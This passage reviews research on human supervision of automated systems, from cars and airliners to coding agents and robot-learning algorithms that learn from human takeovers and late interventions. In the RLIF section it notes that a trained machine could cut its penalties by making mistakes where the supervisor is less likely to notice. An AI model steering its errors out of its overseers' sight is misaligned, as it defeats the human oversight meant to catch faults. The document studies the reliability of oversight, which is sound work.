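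That is plausible, since somebody who approves each command has little need to interrupt. But the interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people catch errors. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. The figures also compare people who had used the product for different lengths of time, and those who distrusted it may have stopped using it early. Experienced users may or may not have been watching during the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt.

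### Errors in finished work

An agent's mistake may also be in its finished work, where the supervisor has no single command to refuse. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. The code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and passed them with a hidden defect on the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

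Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants more skilled in the programming language fixed more defects (57% for advanced programmers, 17% for beginners), but those with more experience with agents did not.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 1 of 11 figure comes from six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

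Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. A supervisor who appears inactive may therefore be checking more carefully than one who is busy.

Passing the checks seems to have persuaded many participants that the code was right. In interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some of them also treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. In the *Hedwig* survey, 13 of the 21 users named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern.

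In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a clearer display helped people find a web-browsing agent's errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 people. In the first study, before the display was designed, participants and the agent together got 10 of 12 attempts at a ticket-price calculation wrong. One participant doing an easier task, ordering a pizza, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two. The new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but when people using it missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

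### How software agents differ from cars

Supervising a software agent, like supervising a car, encourages complacency because the machine is usually right. The timing differs, because an agent that has asked for approval can wait for hours, so slow reactions don't explain a mistake the user misses at that point. Many mistakes can also be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible, though it used its own model to classify them. Reaction time matters again once a user turns approvals off. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user often has less time than that to spot and stop a bad command.

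Software errors can also stay hidden much longer. A car's drift out of its lane is noticeable within seconds, while a defect in a billing program may not show until the program handles an unusual customer months later. By then, the user has accepted the work and may not remember which agent wrote it.

In the table below, the times for air traffic control and finished software are rough judgements, because none of these experiments measured them.

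| Setting | Typical time available | What the supervisor must detect | Main observed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partially automated car | A few seconds | A hazard the car will not handle | Waiting for the car to act |
| Conditionally automated car | About 10 s or more after a request | The request, then the traffic around the car | Harsh or unsteady control after taking over |
| Airliner in routine flight | Seconds to minutes | A wrong altitude or speed | Missing it while busy or daydreaming |
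| Airliner after the autopilot disconnects | Under a minute in the case of Air France 447 | What has failed and how the aircraft is flying | Excessive inputs and an unheeded stall warning |
| Air traffic control | Probably minutes | Two aircraft getting too close | Falling vigilance in brain signals, with no count of missed conflicts |
| Remote help for several vehicles | Minutes, if the vehicle can stop safely | Which vehicle needs help, and why | None measured, but calculated waits rise steeply with fleet size |
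| Exploring robot | Tens of seconds or more | Whether the robot is stuck or will free itself | Early, unhelpful interventions by novices |
| Software agent asking for approval | No limit | A dangerous command among routine ones | Approving it, probably without reading |
| Software agent's finished work | Hours to months | A plausible error that passes the tests | Accepting it with high confidence |

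## What a late or missing intervention says about the supervisor's wishes

A learning system that uses interventions as evidence has to infer what a supervisor wanted from what the supervisor did, which is hard because a careful approval and a careless one look the same in the log. But if we know roughly how often supervisors miss problems and how late they respond, we can calculate how much evidence an intervention, or the lack of one, provides.

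### From a fault to an intervention

Divide the machine's record into ten-second intervals. In some of them a fault begins, meaning that the machine starts doing something the supervisor would want to stop if they saw it clearly. The supervisor notices the fault with probability N and acts after a random delay. If the fault passes or ends in a crash before then, the record contains no intervention. The hit rate is therefore

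H = N × G(T)

where T is how long the fault lasts and G(T) is the probability that the delay is shorter than T.

Slow responses can lower the hit rate as much as inattention. A supervisor might notice 90% of faults, with log-normally distributed response times that average 3.5 seconds and have a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. If faults last ten seconds, almost every response arrives in time and the hit rate is 90%. If they last four seconds, only 71% of responses arrive in time and the hit rate falls to 64%.

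Supervisors also intervene when there is no fault. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars on real roads. They analysed only 6,206 (38%), excluding those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at something like a red light, and those where the video did not make the situation clear. A system that can't recognise planned takeovers will treat them as signs that the driver was unhappy with its driving.

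### What the evidence is worth

Suppose faults begin in a share p of intervals, and the supervisor intervenes in a share F of the intervals without one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that there was a fault:

P(fault | intervention) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

P(fault | non-intervention) = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the supervisor's behaviour if there is a fault, divided by its probability if there isn't. If the supervisor intervenes with probability H when there is a fault and F when there isn't, the ratio is H/F for an intervention and (1 − H)/(1 − F) for non-intervention. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that nothing was wrong.

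The next table uses invented rates, with faults in 2% of intervals and false alarms in 1%.

| | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an intervention | 90 | 60 |
| Probability of a fault after an intervention | 65% | 55% |
| Likelihood ratio of non-intervention | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of a fault after non-intervention | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The fall in the hit rate weakens non-intervention as evidence much more than it weakens intervention. An intervention's likelihood ratio is proportional to the hit rate, which fell by a third, while the ratio for non-intervention is proportional to the miss rate, which quadrupled from 10% to 40%. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, an intervention loses 9% of its weight and non-intervention loses 60%.

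False alarms weaken the evidence an intervention provides but barely change the evidence from non-intervention. If planned turns raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 4% while the hit rate stays at 90%, the probability of a fault after an intervention drops from 65% to 31%. The likelihood ratio for non-intervention stays at about 0.10.

The chance of an unseen fault is only 0.8%, mainly because 98% of intervals had no fault to miss. But over 100,000 intervals, missed faults rise from 200 to 800, and a system that treats non-intervention as approval will learn that the supervisor was content with all 800.

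Repeated non-interventions can make up for a low hit rate, but only if the supervisor's misses are independent. Suppose the machine does the same questionable thing five times and the supervisor never steps in. At a hit rate of 60%, the five likelihood ratios multiply to about 0.01, which is as strong as two non-interventions at 90%. But if the supervisor sleeps through a third of all drives and catches 90% of faults in the others, the overall hit rate is still 60%, yet five non-interventions within one drive have a combined ratio of about 0.35, which is hardly stronger evidence than a single non-intervention.

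### Doing nothing as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot should interpret nearly everything a person does as a choice between options. A person with an off switch can press it or do nothing. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in reward between two options into the probability of choosing the better one. If stopping is better by 3 points, the formula predicts that the person will press the switch 95% of the time, so doing nothing would be strong evidence that carrying on was not that much worse than stopping.

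That inference requires the person to have considered pressing the switch. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the effects of that mistake. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

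A supervisor who misses a fault never considers intervening. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations on small grids, a wrong assumption about which options the person considered often made no difference to how well the robot behaved, but in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, state the usual assumption plainly: if people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough". Their mathematical model is more careful than that. It gives the probability of an intervention as

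P(intervention) = Φ(A − e)

where A is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, e is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is 2 and e is 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time. If the person expects the robot to deal with the problem just as well, A is 0 and the figure drops to 16%.

This fits the Volvo drivers who did nothing because they wrongly expected their car to brake. Their inaction doesn't mean they didn't mind hitting the object. The model has no separate term for a supervisor who is looking at a phone, but multiplying the result by the probability of noticing would be a simple way to add one.

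### Which action to blame

When the supervisor does intervene, the system has to infer which of the machine's earlier actions prompted the intervention. This is a credit assignment problem, and the answer depends on how long the supervisor took to react.

The mean delay of 3.5 seconds and standard deviation of 1.2 seconds are close to the figures in Liang and colleagues' review for young drivers taking over in heavy traffic (3.52 and 1.17 seconds). Using the same log-normal calculation as for the older drivers who were reading, the logarithm of the delay has a mean of 1.197 and a standard deviation of 0.333. Nine delays in ten then fall between exp(1.197 − 1.645 × 0.333) and exp(1.197 + 1.645 × 0.333), or about 1.9 and 5.7 seconds. If the machine takes ten actions a second, the fault probably began between 19 and 57 steps before the takeover.

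A system that penalizes only the last five steps before an intervention covers only the last half second. Under this distribution, the chance that the fault began that late is less than one in a million. By then the machine may have been braking to correct its mistake, in which case the penalty teaches it not to brake. If it was still making the mistake, penalizing those steps is partly right, but the system learns little about how the mistake started. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a robot veers off its path and an expert stops it just short of a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

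A better rule would blame each earlier step in proportion to the probability that the fault began there. With these delays, no step would get more than about 4% of the blame. Blaming all the steps from 19 to 57 back equally is cruder, because some of them came before the fault. If the delay was 3.5 seconds, for example, those are the steps more than 35 back. Over many episodes this error partly corrects itself, because harmless actions also occur in long stretches without an intervention.

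The 3.5 seconds were measured from an alert. In a silent failure the supervisor must also notice that something is wrong, so the system has to look further back, with no alert to mark when the delay began. Wang and Zhou had this difficulty with their road data and timed everything from the moment the automation switched off. That moment is slightly late, because in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began doing so before the automation disengaged. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, less than one step, so it matters far less than not knowing when the fault began.

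Learning each supervisor's usual delay would help only a little in interpreting the timing of an intervention. In the silent-failure experiment by Mole and colleagues, about 61% of the variability in when drivers responded came from variation within individual drivers, and about 35% came from differences between drivers.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Some of these errors are random and average out. If a supervisor's delays have a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, the average of 100 independent delays is typically within about 0.12 seconds of the true mean. A systematic error pushes every estimate in the same direction, so more data makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

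Delay is systematic in part because it depends on urgency. Mole and colleagues found that drivers' average response time to a silent steering failure was roughly

response time = 0.64 × time budget − 0.33 seconds.

That gives 1.6 seconds for a failure that would take the car off the road in 3 seconds, and 4.8 seconds for one that would take 8. If a system assumes the midpoint, 3.2 seconds, for both, it will go back 16 steps too far after the urgent failures and attribute the takeover to actions that came before anything was wrong. After the slower failures, it will stop 16 steps short of where the drift began, and collecting more takeovers would not correct either error.

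The hit rate also changes systematically, because people miss more when the machine is reliable and when they have been watching for a long time. Zhu and colleagues expect the same during training, as experts come to trust an improving system to recover from small mistakes. Suppose training halves the share of intervals with a fault, from 2% to 1%, while the supervisor's hit rate falls from 90% to 60%:

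| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals with a fault | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Faults that lead to an intervention | 1.8% of intervals | 0.6% of intervals |
| Faults the supervisor misses | 0.2% of intervals | 0.4% of intervals |

Faults have fallen by half, and the number that nobody catches has doubled. Interventions have fallen by two-thirds, so anyone judging progress by them would overestimate the drop in faults.

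Misses do less harm when they are equally likely for every kind of fault. Researchers have worked this out for a related problem, in which a computer learns from examples labelled as positive and others with no label. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey the field. Medical records are one of their examples, since they list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. An intervention is like a diagnosis, and non-intervention is like a blank entry, which may mean good health or a missed illness. (The match is imperfect because this theory assumes that positive labels are always right, so it has no false alarms.)

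If the supervisor is equally likely to catch every fault, the situations with the most interventions also have the most faults, and dividing the intervention rate by the hit rate gives the true fault rate. If the hit rate varies between situations, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the machine makes a mistake at 10% of busy junctions, where the supervisor catches 90% of them, and on 20% of quiet bends, where the supervisor is daydreaming and catches 30%. The supervisor then intervenes at 9% of junctions and on 6% of bends, so the machine's driving wrongly appears better on bends when measured by interventions.

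A similar bias is likely whenever supervisors catch mainly the obvious faults. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labelled examples are often the more obvious positives. They found that allowing for this bias improved results even when they didn't know exactly how it worked.

What people do after taking over is also biased evidence of how they like to drive. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. A system comparing the two periods might infer that the driver had made things worse, when the driver may just have needed time to brake. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3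 seconds, and it keeps falling until the driver brakes at least 3.3 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead.

Corrections to robots can be poor for less excusable reasons. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after each human action, and how many it would need after the action their reference policy rated best. On average, the human's action left 3.16 times as many steps in corrections and 1.91 times as many in ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the stretches under human control ended with the robot further from its goal than it was at the start. Depending on the participant, the human's action scored better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A system that always preferred the human's action would therefore often be wrong by this measure, although the measure may penalise people for taking a different approach.

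There is also a theoretical reason to work on the model of the supervisor instead of just collecting more data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × D

where D measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, on average, and k depends on how strongly behaviour changes with the reward. The amount of data does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee improves only when the model of the person does. The conditions matter. Without them, Hong and colleagues could construct cases in which a tiny error in the model led to a huge error in the reward, though they consider such cases unlikely in practice.

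A system can still learn from a flawed supervisor if it knows what the flaws are. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person was close to rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. By the same logic, a system that knows its supervisor reliably responds four seconds late can learn from them more easily than a system that assumes a half-second delay when the real delay is two seconds.

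### Records that would help

A system cannot work out the supervisor's hit rate just by counting interventions. If faults occur in 2% of intervals, the hit rate is 90%, and false alarms occur in 1% of fault-free intervals, the supervisor intervenes in 2.78% of intervals. If faults occur in 3% of intervals and the hit rate is 60%, with the same false alarm rate, the supervisor intervenes in 2.77%, and a tiny change in the false alarm rate would make the two figures identical. But when the supervisor does not intervene, the chance of an unseen fault is 0.2% in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

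Bekker and Davis describe the same ambiguity, in which a shortage of labels can mean either that there are few positives or that few of them were labelled. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that we cannot use behaviour alone to separate what people want from how poorly they pursue it, even if we favour simple explanations. The system also needs assumptions about people that it cannot get from watching them.

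The most direct way to estimate the hit rate would be to collect events that are certainly faults, such as the car crossing a solid line for no reason, and measure the share that prompted an intervention. Around 90 such events would be enough to estimate a hit rate near 60% to within about 10 percentage points. But faults that are easy to identify afterwards are probably also easy to notice at the time, so the estimate is likely to be too high for subtle faults.

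Eye tracking would show which non-interventions to ignore. Suppose a supervisor looks at the road two-thirds of the time, catches 85% of faults when looking and 10% when not, and has a 1% false alarm rate in both cases. The overall hit rate is 60%, which gives non-intervention a likelihood ratio of 0.40. Split by gaze, the ratio is 0.15 when the supervisor was looking and 0.91 when they weren't. The system could therefore ignore non-interventions from when the supervisor was looking away and lose very little information. Gaze doesn't show what someone is thinking, though, and most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking straight ahead.

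Time on watch and time since the machine last failed are both easy to record. The system could use them to assume a lower hit rate late in a long, uneventful drive, provided it had enough known faults from such periods to estimate that rate.

A log of alerts would let the system measure delay from each alert and separate requested takeovers from those the supervisor chose to make. A driver who takes over after a request is mostly doing as asked, so the takeover is weak evidence that they disliked how the car was driving. Indicator signals and the planned route could likewise identify many of the takeovers before a turn or an exit.

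When a fault triggers no alert, the machine's own sensors might show when it began. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple model of how drivers brake after a takeover, then used it to simulate what a person would have done while the automation was still on. A takeover became more likely the more the car's closing speed on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, exceeded the simulated driver's. Adding this comparison improved the accuracy of takeover predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could still help to date the start of a fault, but it covers only car-following.

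The supervisor's experience also matters. In the robot experiment by Jiang and colleagues, experienced operators waited longer than novices, yet one experienced operator said afterwards that with more patience they might have seen the robot correct itself. The log would show only an intervention, so it's worth asking supervisors what they were reacting to. Zhu and colleagues think people generally know in hindsight how late they were, though not to the second.

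## Learning algorithms that allow for late interventions

Researchers have allowed for slow human reactions in learning algorithms since at least 2009, but the early corrections covered delays of less than a second. A supervisor who has to notice a fault and take the controls takes several times longer. Most later algorithms that learn from takeovers do not estimate this delay, and the one that does relies on supervisors to report how late they were.

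### Spreading feedback over earlier steps

The early algorithms learned from praise and criticism rather than takeovers. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In TAMER, a person watches a machine act and scores its behaviour. According to UT Austin, TAMER learns to predict the score each action would get and picks the action with the highest prediction, ignoring later consequences.

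By the time someone presses a button to score an action, the action is already over, so TAMER divides the score among several recent actions. For machines that act quickly, a typical setting spreads the score evenly over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues explain in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). At 30 actions a second, about 18 actions each get 5 or 6% of the score.

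MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, first subtracts a fixed reaction time, set to about 0.2 seconds. It then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which each action's weight shrinks by a constant factor at every step. They usually set this factor to 0.95, which halves the weight about every 0.45 seconds. For a stronger kind of praise they used 0.9999, which halves the weight in nearly four minutes, so praise at the end of a long manoeuvre also strengthens the actions that began it. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

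The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports good results with a delay of just over 1 second. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

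These settings would not work for takeovers. With the delays used earlier, which average 3.5 seconds, only about one takeover in 100,000 would come within 0.8 seconds of the mistake, so TAMER's window would almost always miss the mistake. COACH's usual trace would give an action taken 3.5 seconds before the feedback less than 1% of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before. A window reaching back 6 seconds would include most mistakes, but at 30 actions a second it would contain 180 actions, many of them harmless.

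MacGlashan and colleagues also found that people judge an action against what they have come to expect. Their participants trained a virtual dog, whose behaviour the researchers had programmed in advance, and scored each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. People whose dog had previously done worse gave the first step an average of +9.8, while people whose dog had taken that route all along gave it −18.3. If supervisors also raise their standards as a machine improves, they may start intervening over faults they once let pass. Growing trust would have the opposite effect, so supervisors may respond differently to the same fault at different stages of training.

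### Marking the steps before a takeover

A machine can also learn by copying what a person does, but a small error can take it into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger error. HG-DAgger, by Kelly and colleagues, deals with this by having a person supervise the machine and take over when necessary. The machine then learns to copy what the person did during the takeovers.

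HG-DAgger does not use the machine's own actions, so it cannot penalize the wrong one. Late takeovers still harm its training, because they provide examples of escaping an emergency but few of avoiding one.

The method in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), as Zhu and colleagues describe it, marks the states in a short window before each takeover as bad and states without an intervention as good. The machine then learns to avoid bad states as well as to copy the human. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

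The result depends on the length of the window, which Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) point out in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* has to be tuned carefully. With the half-second window and 3.5-second delay from the earlier example, the method marks the start of the mistake and the next three seconds as good, which is worse than ignoring them.

A longer window can label many harmless steps as bad. This is probably why the method performed poorly when Zhu and colleagues marked all 30 steps before each takeover as bad.

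### Penalising only the takeover

Other methods penalise a single step. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a penalty from the reward only at the first step under human control. (This is not the team that tested 15-second warnings.) In the paper's driving tasks, the penalty is as large as the one for a crash. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the only reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so the machine learns to avoid interruptions.

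Reinforcement learning can penalise just one step, rather than marking five, and still allow for delay because it passes the penalty back to earlier actions. It estimates the total future reward that follows each action, usually counting later rewards slightly less. If each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward or penalty by 1%, a penalty of 1 still counts as 0.70 for an action 35 steps earlier. Over many runs, actions that make a takeover more likely get lower estimates than the alternatives, while harmless actions do not.

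Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas penalising the takeover should teach it to avoid that situation.

Penalizing the machine for a takeover works best if its state at that moment still shows what was wrong. Suppose a car drifts and corrects itself, and the driver grabs the wheel a second later. The penalty falls on a car driving normally in its lane, and the algorithm can't connect the penalty to the drift unless its description of the state includes the recent past.

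The simulated supervisors in Luo and colleagues' experiments never reacted late in this way. At each step they compared their own action with the machine's, and when theirs was better by a set margin, they intervened 95% of the time. In one walking task, the supervisor's own control scored about 20 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. With random interventions, RLIF scored 19, so in this task it learned mainly from when the supervisor intervened. In a hopping task, RLIF still scored between 75 and 104 with random interventions, so it must have learned partly from something else, such as its starting data.

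Results with real people are mixed. In Luo and colleagues' own test, a robot arm was inserting a peg with a 100% success rate after 20 minutes of supervised practice. But when Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise a simulated arm, RLIF did not learn the tasks within the allowed number of steps.

RLIF is also vulnerable to missed interventions, because a mistake that nobody notices scores 0, the highest possible score. The supervisor in the earlier example catches 90% of mistakes at junctions and 30% of those on quiet bends, so a mistake at a junction is penalized three times as often as an equally serious one on a bend. The machine could reduce its penalties by making its mistakes where the supervisor is less likely to notice them. Luo and colleagues found that performance fell when their simulated supervisor became a worse judge of the machine's actions.

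Peng and colleagues use a method that doesn't require identifying when the robot made its mistake. While the human is in control, the method compares the human's action with the one the robot would have taken at that moment, and assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the robot's. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in 15 minutes each. But the method assumes that the human's actions are optimal, and it assigns the −1 to what the robot would have done in the emergency, not to the earlier actions that led to it.

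### Learning from Delayed Interventions

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, starts with a model of the supervisor. The expert gives each of the machine's actions a cost, adds up the costs over a recent window, and intervenes when the total passes a threshold:

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α

Here c is the cost of the action at each step, w is the length of the window and α is the threshold. An attentive expert has a lower threshold than a distracted one. Suppose a drifting car adds 0.1 to the total at every step and the window covers 30 steps. An expert with a threshold of 1 intervenes after about 10 steps, and one with a threshold of 2.5 after about 25. An expert with a threshold of 4 never intervenes, because the total levels off at about 3.

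Under this rule, a drift with half the penalty per step takes twice as long to trigger a takeover. This roughly matches Mole and colleagues' experiment, in which drivers responded later to gentler silent steering failures.

The system cannot observe the threshold, so it asks for it. After each takeover, or once all the data are in, the expert chooses one of four labels:

| Label | Situation when the expert took over |
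|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | A critical state that needed immediate action |
| 4 | Too late to save the run |

The labels record how bad the situation had become, not how many seconds had passed, so an expert who reacted at once might still choose label 3 if another car suddenly cut in.

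Next, the system compares pairs of window-length segments, one that ended in a takeover and one that did not. If the interrupted segment's threshold is at least as high as the uninterrupted one's, the interrupted segment must have been worse. For example, a segment that passed a threshold of 2 was worse than one that stayed below 1. If the interrupted segment has a threshold of 1 and the uninterrupted one has 3, the system does not rank them, since a distracted expert may have let something worse pass. Non-intervention therefore counts for less when the expert was less attentive.

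The system then trains a cost function to agree with these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with costs in place of rewards. Harmless actions keep a low cost because they also appear in quiet segments. Actions that appear mostly before takeovers get a high cost, without anyone having to identify the step where the mistake began.

Comparisons alone do not constrain the cost function enough, so Zhu and colleagues also add random errors to the expert's actions and train the function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the error. Without this step, the trained car failed in 99% of highway runs. Finally, they train the machine to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

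### Results with late interventions

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human experts in three simulated driving tasks. A run failed if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway failure rate | Roundabout failure rate | Intersection failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
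| Spencer and colleagues' method | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The large improvement is on the highway, where the experts intervened more than 2,200 times, compared with about 800 times at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection. The method may need that much data to work well. Even on the highway, the car still drives badly, failing in a third of its runs.

In the highway task, the car drove fastest with Spencer and colleagues' method but failed every time. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to the method's assumption that experts approve of whatever they don't interrupt, which makes the cost function too optimistic when experts react late. That explanation is plausible, but the method failed less often than HG-DAgger in the other two tasks, so its 100% failure rate on the highway is not typical.

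Learning from Delayed Interventions also used extra data. The researchers ran the car without supervision and automatically assigned label 4 to each crash, which let the system learn from faults that nobody had caught. Without these runs, its highway failure rate was 0.50, which is a fairer comparison with HG-DAgger's 0.85.

The method's performance depends heavily on the labels. During data collection, the researchers gave the experts a target threshold for each run. Training the system on those targets instead of the experts' own reports raised the failure rate from 0.34 to 0.58. This removed nearly half of the method's advantage over HG-DAgger, although the method still did better than the others.

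This dependence on self-reports is the method's main weakness. After seeing a crash, an expert may choose a label that reflects the outcome more than their own attention. An expert who never noticed a fault that happened to pass has nothing to report, so the system may treat that stretch as if someone had been watching it closely.

To measure the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid body, using three equally large sets of interventions that differed in delay. Its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. On the long-delay data, Learning from Delayed Interventions scored 3,863, recovering about three-fifths of the reward that HG-DAgger lost when delays were long rather than short.

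The humanoid is too difficult for people to control, so a program acted as the expert. It intervened when its accumulated cost passed a threshold, exactly as the method assumes. The test is good evidence that late interventions make worse training data, but little evidence of how well the method would work with a person who was looking at a phone.

### Using takeovers as suggestions

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, is not designed to identify which action caused a takeover. They based it on their study of eight supervisors over 24 training runs, in which takeovers tended to follow stalled progress and many corrections were no better than the robot's own actions.

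The researchers first modeled when people intervene. Their model treats a takeover as likely when the robot's estimated prospects have not improved enough over a recent stretch. On held-out data, 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11.4% for a model that reacts to individual bad actions and 8.4% for random guessing. Tracking progress improves the predictions, but most of the timing remains unexplained.

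Even this rough model made simulated tests more realistic. Simulations with the progress model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as trials with four human supervisors. Simulations with the other two models did not, so an algorithm may do well with a simulated supervisor because the supervisor's timing is unrealistic.

Q-OIL gives the robot a small bonus for every step under human control, which encourages it to explore what the human was trying to do. The robot also learns to copy the human's actions, but only weakly. A separate task reward, for example from an image classifier that detects whether a pen is in the bowl, defines success.

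The bonus can also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. In reinforcement learning, a *critic* estimates the total future reward after each action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state. Suppose a human takes over for 10 steps, each step earns a bonus of 0.1, and future rewards count 1% less for each step of delay. The critic values the takeover at about 0.96 in bonuses, which adds about 0.95 to the value of the mistake just before it. If completing the task earns 1, the critic values a mistake that leads to a takeover almost as highly as completing the task.

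Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic, which guides the robot's choices, calculates

value = task reward + bonus + discount × task critic's value of the next state.

A step under human control still gets its own bonus of 0.1. The mistake before it gets none because the human was not yet in control, and the task critic's value contains no bonus to pass back to it. In a small navigation test with a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the machine had visited, and the machine got stuck. With two critics, it reached the goal. Peng and colleagues' method may have the same problem, because it gives human actions a positive value and passes values back through a single critic, though their robots learned successfully.

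Teegavarapu and colleagues then tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers during training instead of 36. Only a few people supervised each of these experiments, so the size of the advantage could change with other supervisors.

Late and missed takeovers do less damage in Q-OIL because the task reward doesn't depend on them. If the supervisor stops paying attention, the robot gets fewer hints but keeps the same goal. But Q-OIL needs someone to define success in advance. If the reward is for completing trips, a car that brakes too sharply for its passengers still completes every trip, and Q-OIL has no way to learn from a takeover that the passengers disliked the braking.

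### A trained agent in place of the supervisor

Another approach is to let a machine decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* describes an agent that repeatedly chooses which of three controllers should run a robot arm: the policy being trained, a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or a program that follows a plan for the task. The agent learns to make the choice that gives the most task reward, minus a penalty for using help. It also regularly makes the policy work unaided, which shows how much the policy has improved.

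Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for the best alternatives, a difference of 18 successes in 300 attempts. The difference in human effort was larger, with people controlling 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% under a standard method in which an operator makes the corrections.

Automated and human interventions together still took up 56% of the robot's steps. When the researchers removed the program with the task plan, the success rate fell to zero in both tasks they tried. Some of the human work has presumably moved from supervising the robot to preparing that program.

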